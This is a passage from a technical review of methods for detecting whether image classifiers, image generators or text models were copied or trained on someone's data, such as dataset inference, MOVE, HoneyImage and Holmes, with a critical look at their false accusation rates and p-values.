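Two precautions reduce false differences. The paraphrasing generator must be a different type of model from the suspect model, because a diffusion model would predict another diffusion model's pictures unusually well. Łapacz and colleagues also compress and reconstruct the suspect pictures with part of the paraphrasing generator, so that both groups have similar digital flaws. For one large model, estimates from 1,000 pictures took about 42 minutes on one processor and were off by 0.058 on average.

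They left out the case where the developer used none of the pictures, arguing that existing dataset inference already covers it. But that test needs real held-out pictures, which their method is meant to replace. Without results for an unused collection, nobody can tell whether an estimate of 5% means that the developer used some of the pictures or none.

### Copied image generators

In August 2026, *Membership is Ownership* returned to the original question of whether somebody had copied a model. The owner of a diffusion model keeps part of the training set secret, for example 5,000 of CIFAR10's 50,000 photographs. A verifier adds noise to each secret photograph at 50 random levels, has the suspect model reconstruct the photograph each time, and records the 25th percentile of the errors. Unusually low errors on enough of the photographs count as evidence of copying, subject to a further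 check against public models.

The error separated training photographs from new ones with a score of 0.982 on the original model, and at least 0.976 after fine-tuning or adding random noise to its parameters. But when a thief trained a new model from scratch on 50,000 pictures generated by the stolen one, the score was 0.492, no better than guessing, and the test didn't flag the copy.

The distilled image generator's reconstruction errors showed no sign of the owner's private knowledge, though the generator may still retain some of it. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, classifiers distilled without any real photographs kept a margin gap.

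## Attempts to limit false accusations, 2021 to 2026

A false positive rate describes a population of honest models, but the owner has only one suspect model to measure, and testing it on more photographs doesn't reveal how other honest models would behave. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the rate as

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f, x) \in S\right].$$

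Here $D_0$ is a training set without the disputed data $x$, $f$ is a model trained on it, $T$ is the measurement, and $S$ is the range of results that counts as proof. The probability is taken over all the models that training on $D_0$ might have produced. Many tests instead fix one model and count how often other examples give a result in $S$.

A test's false positive rate on the comparison examples can be very different from its rate on the disputed example. Suppose half of all honest models have a loss (a measure of error) of 0 on the disputed example and the other half have a loss of 1, while all honest models have a loss of 1 on every comparison example. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would have a false positive rate of zero on the comparison examples, but it would flag half of all honest models on the disputed example.

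Researchers can measure the true rate of false accusations for small classifiers by training many of them independently. For a large commercial model, outsiders don't know the training data and couldn't afford to retrain the model. Researchers have tried three ways around this problem: planting something in the training data that an independently trained model wouldn't learn, comparing the suspect model with models known not to be stolen, and choosing the evidence at random.

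### MOVE: planting a painting style

After dataset inference flagged their honest models in the split-half experiments, Li and colleagues proposed planting a feature that none of the original photographs has. Their method, later extended as MOVE, has four steps:

1. The owner repaints 10% of the training photographs in the style of an oil painting, using a style-transfer network, and keeps the correct labels.
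2. The owner trains the model to be deployed on the altered collection, and a benign model on the original photographs.
3. The owner trains a classifier to tell these two models apart by their responses to the repainted pictures. With white-box access, it uses the sign of the gradient for each of the model's parameters. With black-box access, it uses the change in the predicted probabilities between a photograph and five versions of its repainted copy, some of them flipped or shifted.
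4. The owner applies the classifier to the suspect model and the benign model, and uses a paired t-test to check whether it recognises the planted style more often in the suspect.

The table gives the p-values that Li and colleagues report for honest models, where a low value is a false accusation.

| Data and access | Dataset inference | MOVE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, white-box | $10^{-31}$ | 1.00 |
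| CIFAR10, black-box | $10^{-38}$ | 0.98 |
| 20 ImageNet classes, white-box | $10^{-10}$ | 0.99 |
| 20 ImageNet classes, black-box | $10^{-50}$ | 0.97 |

MOVE also detected every stolen copy in the main experiments, including extracted ones, with p-values of about $10^{-3}$ or less. When a thief made a copy of a copy, the p-value was still no higher than 0.01.

The first figure for dataset inference is hard to believe because it implies far stronger evidence of theft against the honest model than against an exact copy of the owner's model. Using ten images, the test gave the copy a p-value of only $10^{-4}$. In the 2021 version of the comparison, the honest model's p-value was 1.00, but the p-values for the six thefts are the same in both versions. Li and colleagues don't explain the change.

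MOVE's p-values don't establish a false positive rate either, because the t-test compares the suspect with a single benign model, the same one the classifier was trained to label as benign. Another benign model might respond differently to painted pictures, perhaps because its training data included some paintings. With enough pictures, the t-test would detect that difference and falsely indicate theft.

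MOVE has an advantage for owners with sensitive data, who could query the suspect model with public photographs repainted in the planted style without revealing private ones. For a distilled CIFAR10 copy, repainted test photographs worked about as well as repainted training photographs, with p-values of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$ respectively.

MOVE requires the owner to plant the style in the data before training, whereas dataset inference was meant to work on models already in service. Training on the altered data did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR10, but reduced it by two percentage points on the ImageNet classes. Black-box MOVE also needs the suspect model's output probabilities, not just its labels.

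Planting features may be harder for owners who start from a pre-trained model, as many now do. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) used MOVE's repainted photographs to fine-tune a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and MOVE then failed to recognise an exact copy of that network ($p = 0.55$). But the network had barely learned from the repainted photographs. It labelled only 17.5% of them correctly, compared with 88.2% for a model trained from scratch, so longer fine-tuning might have helped.

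### HoneyImage: altering the hardest photographs

A thief who looks through the training data could easily notice oil paintings. In *HoneyImage*, Zhu, Han and Yang (2025) make nearly invisible changes. The owner splits the private collection in half, trains a model on each half, and uses each model to find photographs in the other half that it gets badly wrong. The owner selects the hardest, about 3% of the collection in the experiments, and leaves their labels unchanged.

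The owner then adjusts these photographs over 20 rounds, changing each pixel value by at most 4, to widen the difference in loss between a model trained on them and one that wasn't. This difference was typically between 1 and 10 for the altered photographs, compared with 0.0001 to 0.1 for randomly chosen ones. To test a suspect model, the owner compares its loss on each altered photograph with the loss of a model trained without them.

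The honest models in these experiments were realistic competitors, trained on another part of the same collection. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, the method flagged 81% of the altered photographs when the suspect had trained on them, and wrongly flagged 13% when it hadn't. The owner can combine the results from 100 photographs, which matters because a 13% error rate is far too high for a verdict based on one. If the errors were independent, the chance of an honest model having more than 25 photographs flagged would be less than 0.1%. The paper doesn't include a combined verdict like this, and the errors may not be independent, since an unusual honest model could have low losses on many of the photographs.

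The comparison of HoneyImage with membership inference is partly unfair. One of the older attacks did worse than guessing, flagging 31% of the skin photographs the model had used and 66% of those it hadn't. But its score for separating the two groups was 0.64, which is better than guessing and suggests that the researchers set its threshold badly. On this fairer measure, HoneyImage scored 0.89 and the best of the older attacks scored 0.68. The paper doesn't compare HoneyImage with dataset inference.

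It also doesn't test extraction. HoneyImage works by making a model memorise particular photographs, and an extracted copy may never have trained on them.

### Holmes: subtracting what honest models share

Holmes requires no change to the owner's model or data. It is designed to isolate what the model learned from the owner's particular photographs, as opposed to what any good model for the task would learn. The owner trains two more models for comparison.

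The "poisoned" model starts as a copy of the owner's model. The owner takes the 10% of training photographs that the original learned best, stamps a small mark on each, gives them all the same label, and trains the copy a little further on the altered collection. The copy should still do the task well but lose what the original had learned from those photographs. The "benign" model starts from the same public pre-trained network as the owner's model and is trained on the owner's data without the half that the original learned best.

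If $V$, $P$ and $B$ are the outputs of the owner's, poisoned and benign models, a classifier learns to distinguish

$$V(x) - P(x) \quad \text{from} \quad B(x) - P(x)$$

on the best-learned photographs. For a suspect model $S$, the owner computes $S(x) - P(x)$ on 100 of them and uses a t-test to decide whether the classifier favours the owner's side.

In the main experiments, Holmes detected all six kinds of theft on CIFAR10 and on 200 ImageNet classes, including extraction from labels. Its p-values for the two models that were not stolen were 0.20 and 0.99. Dataset inference wrongly flagged both as stolen, with p-values of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$.

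Zhu and colleagues tested only one honest model for each dataset, and neither was much like a model a competitor would build. The owner's models were fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images, and the honest models came from a different version of CLIP. For CIFAR10, they fine-tuned that version on TinyImages, a large collection of small pictures, but don't explain how they labelled the pictures. For ImageNet, they used 200 classes that the owner's model didn't have.

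Because the classes were different, nearly every Blind Walk on the honest ImageNet model should have ended at zero steps for both private and public photographs, leaving no gap between them. The reported gap for dataset inference was 0.54, the same as for an exact copy of the owner's model. If the researchers followed the 2021 procedure, something other than training must have separated the two groups of photographs.

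The same paper repeats the split-half experiment with fine-tuned models, and dataset inference flags all three honest ones as stolen, with p-values of $10^{-21}$ or less. These models would have been a fairer test of Holmes, but the paper gives no Holmes results for them.

Holmes also separated honest and stolen models by very little on CIFAR10. The classifier's average probability for the owner's side was 52.5% for the copy extracted from labels and 48.5% for the honest model. The null hypothesis puts the dividing line at 50%, but nothing guarantees that other honest models will fall below it. (The honest model's p-value of 0.20 is also odd, because a one-sided test should give more than 0.5 when the average is on the innocent side.)

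The result also depends on the settings. Without the benign model, Holmes flagged the honest CIFAR10 model with a p-value of $10^{-10}$. When the owner poisoned 20% of the photographs instead of 10%, the p-value was 0.04. An owner would need some honest models to find settings that work, and then others to check those settings.

A larger panel could guarantee a limit on the false positive rate. Suppose the owner has $n$ honest models and accuses a suspect only if the suspect scores higher than all of them. If an honest suspect is exchangeable with the panel, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ models, so the false positive rate is at most $1/(n+1)$. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires 99 models. The panel would also have to resemble real competitors' models, whose data and design the owner may not know.

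### Reference models for image generators

*Membership is Ownership* compares public reference models with the owner's model and never with the suspect, although it describes them as representing the null hypothesis. The owner's model must reconstruct the secret photographs better than every reference model does, with a difference of more than two standard deviations and a p-value below $10^{-6}$. This protects a suspect from an accusation based on photographs that any model could reconstruct well, but it doesn't show how models that weren't stolen perform on the test.

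The verifier tests the suspect model separately, using other pictures from the same domain to set an error threshold for each secret photograph. The threshold is low enough that the error of a model that hasn't trained on the photograph should fall below it, which counts as a hit, only 0.1% of the time. Among 5,000 secret photographs, a CIFAR10 model trained without them should have about five hits. The owner's model had about 3,765, and by the binomial formula 20 are enough for a p-value below $10^{-6}$.

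The paper's upper bound of $10^{-6}$ on the false positive rate holds only if the 0.1% hit rate is accurate for every honest suspect. If the true rate were 0.5%, an honest model would average 25 hits, and the suspect test would flag it about 87% of the time. The verifier uses the owner's model to estimate the threshold from the extreme tail of a fitted bell curve. An unrelated model that reconstructs all pictures better than the owner's might have too many hits for that reason alone.

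The difference from reference models is also much smaller for fine-tuned generators. It was 16 to 87 standard deviations for models trained from scratch. For versions of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, it was 2.4 to 2.7 when the reference was another trained version, barely above the required 2.

The verifier needs white-box access to both models. Setting the thresholds would take about 100 hours on one graphics processor, and testing each suspect model would then take 11 minutes.

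### Choosing the evidence at random

Zhang and colleagues propose calculating the false positive rate from a random choice that the owner makes, so that nobody has to know how honest models behave. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before putting it online. Later, the publisher measures the suspect model's loss on the real number and on other numbers that might have been drawn, and ranks them. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is just one of $N$ equally likely candidates, so the probability that it is among the $k$ with the lowest loss is

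$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{k}{N}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, a publisher who accuses only when the real number is among the lowest ten has a false positive rate of at most 1%. This holds even for a very unusual honest model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw. The draw must be uniform and must not influence the suspect's training in any other way.

Zhang and colleagues argue that dataset inference for texts violates both conditions when it compares a published work with unpublished drafts. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so it may be easier for a model to predict even if the model was not trained on it. Publishing a text also changes what other people write.

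They imagine J. K. Rowling drawing her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because many Wikipedia pages mention him. Comparing the two names would then wrongly suggest that the developer had used the novels. Machine-written comparison texts, which Zhao, Maini and colleagues proposed in 2025, don't solve this problem, because nobody has quoted or discussed those texts either.

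Rezaei and Liu (2022) report in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks that correctly identify a training example often also flag similar examples the model never trained on. A developer accused on such evidence could show a judge these errors.

These objections are much weaker against the original use of dataset inference. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed randomly dividing a secret collection, so neither part has appeared online, and photographs that resemble an honest competitor's are equally likely to fall in either part. Both conditions therefore hold unless the suspect learned from the owner's model indirectly, for example by training on web pages that contain the model's answers.

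The owner could set an exact limit on the rate of false accusations by replacing the t-test with a ranking. The owner would redivide the same photographs at random 999 times, calculate the gap each time from the suspect's existing scores, and accuse only if the gap from the real division is among the ten largest of the 1,000. The scorer must not have trained on these photographs. The ranking needs no further queries and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

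Planted evidence could have the same guarantee. An owner using MOVE could draw the painting style at random from 1,000 styles, then rank the styles by how accurately the suspect model labels pictures in each. If the suspect wasn't stolen, the planted style is equally likely to have any rank. MOVE's experiments don't include such a draw, so they don't show whether the planted style would rank high enough when the suspect is a stolen copy.

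Zhang and colleagues recommend two other kinds of evidence for texts. A publisher can watermark a text by randomly dividing the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and favouring the green ones, then check whether the suspect model favours them too. They cite work that detected this preference when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. Alternatively, the publisher can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. The false positive rate is then roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, though nobody can count the continuations exactly.

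### Guarantees, access and extraction

The table compares the methods. "Random division" means the 2021 test with randomly divided data and a ranking.

| Method | False positive rate | Preparation before training | Access | Copies made by extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVE | No guarantee | Repaint 10% of photographs | Probabilities or white-box | Detected |
| HoneyImage | Measured per photograph only | Alter about 3% of photographs | Probabilities | Not tested |
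| Holmes | No guarantee | None | Probabilities | Detected |
| *Membership is Ownership* | $10^{-6}$ if the thresholds are right | Keep evidence photographs secret | White-box | Missed a copy trained on generated pictures |
| Random division | Chosen by the owner | Set aside a random part | Labels | Uncertain |
| Random number in a text | At most $k/N$ | Insert the number | Loss | Unlikely to be detected |

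A random number is unrelated to the model's ordinary task, so a thief who copies only that task will probably leave the number behind, as happened with the early watermarks. Text watermarks may survive copying better if the owner's language model puts them in its answers, because a thief who trains on those answers also trains on the watermark.

The evidence that MOVE and Holmes detect extraction better than older methods comes from their own developers, and some of the older methods clearly weren't working in the comparisons. In the Holmes comparison on ImageNet, entangled watermarks failed to identify even an exact copy of the owner's model ($p = 0.99$). An exact copy contains the same watermark as the original, so the owner's model can't have learned the watermark properly. In MOVE's black-box comparison, on a smaller set of ImageNet classes, the same kind of watermark did identify an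 exact copy ($p = 10^{-48}$).

Random division is the only method in the table that gives an owner of an image classifier a guaranteed false positive rate with label-only access. It doesn't guarantee that a stolen model will be detected, and the 2021 experiments don't show whether extracted copies would have any gap on randomly divided data.
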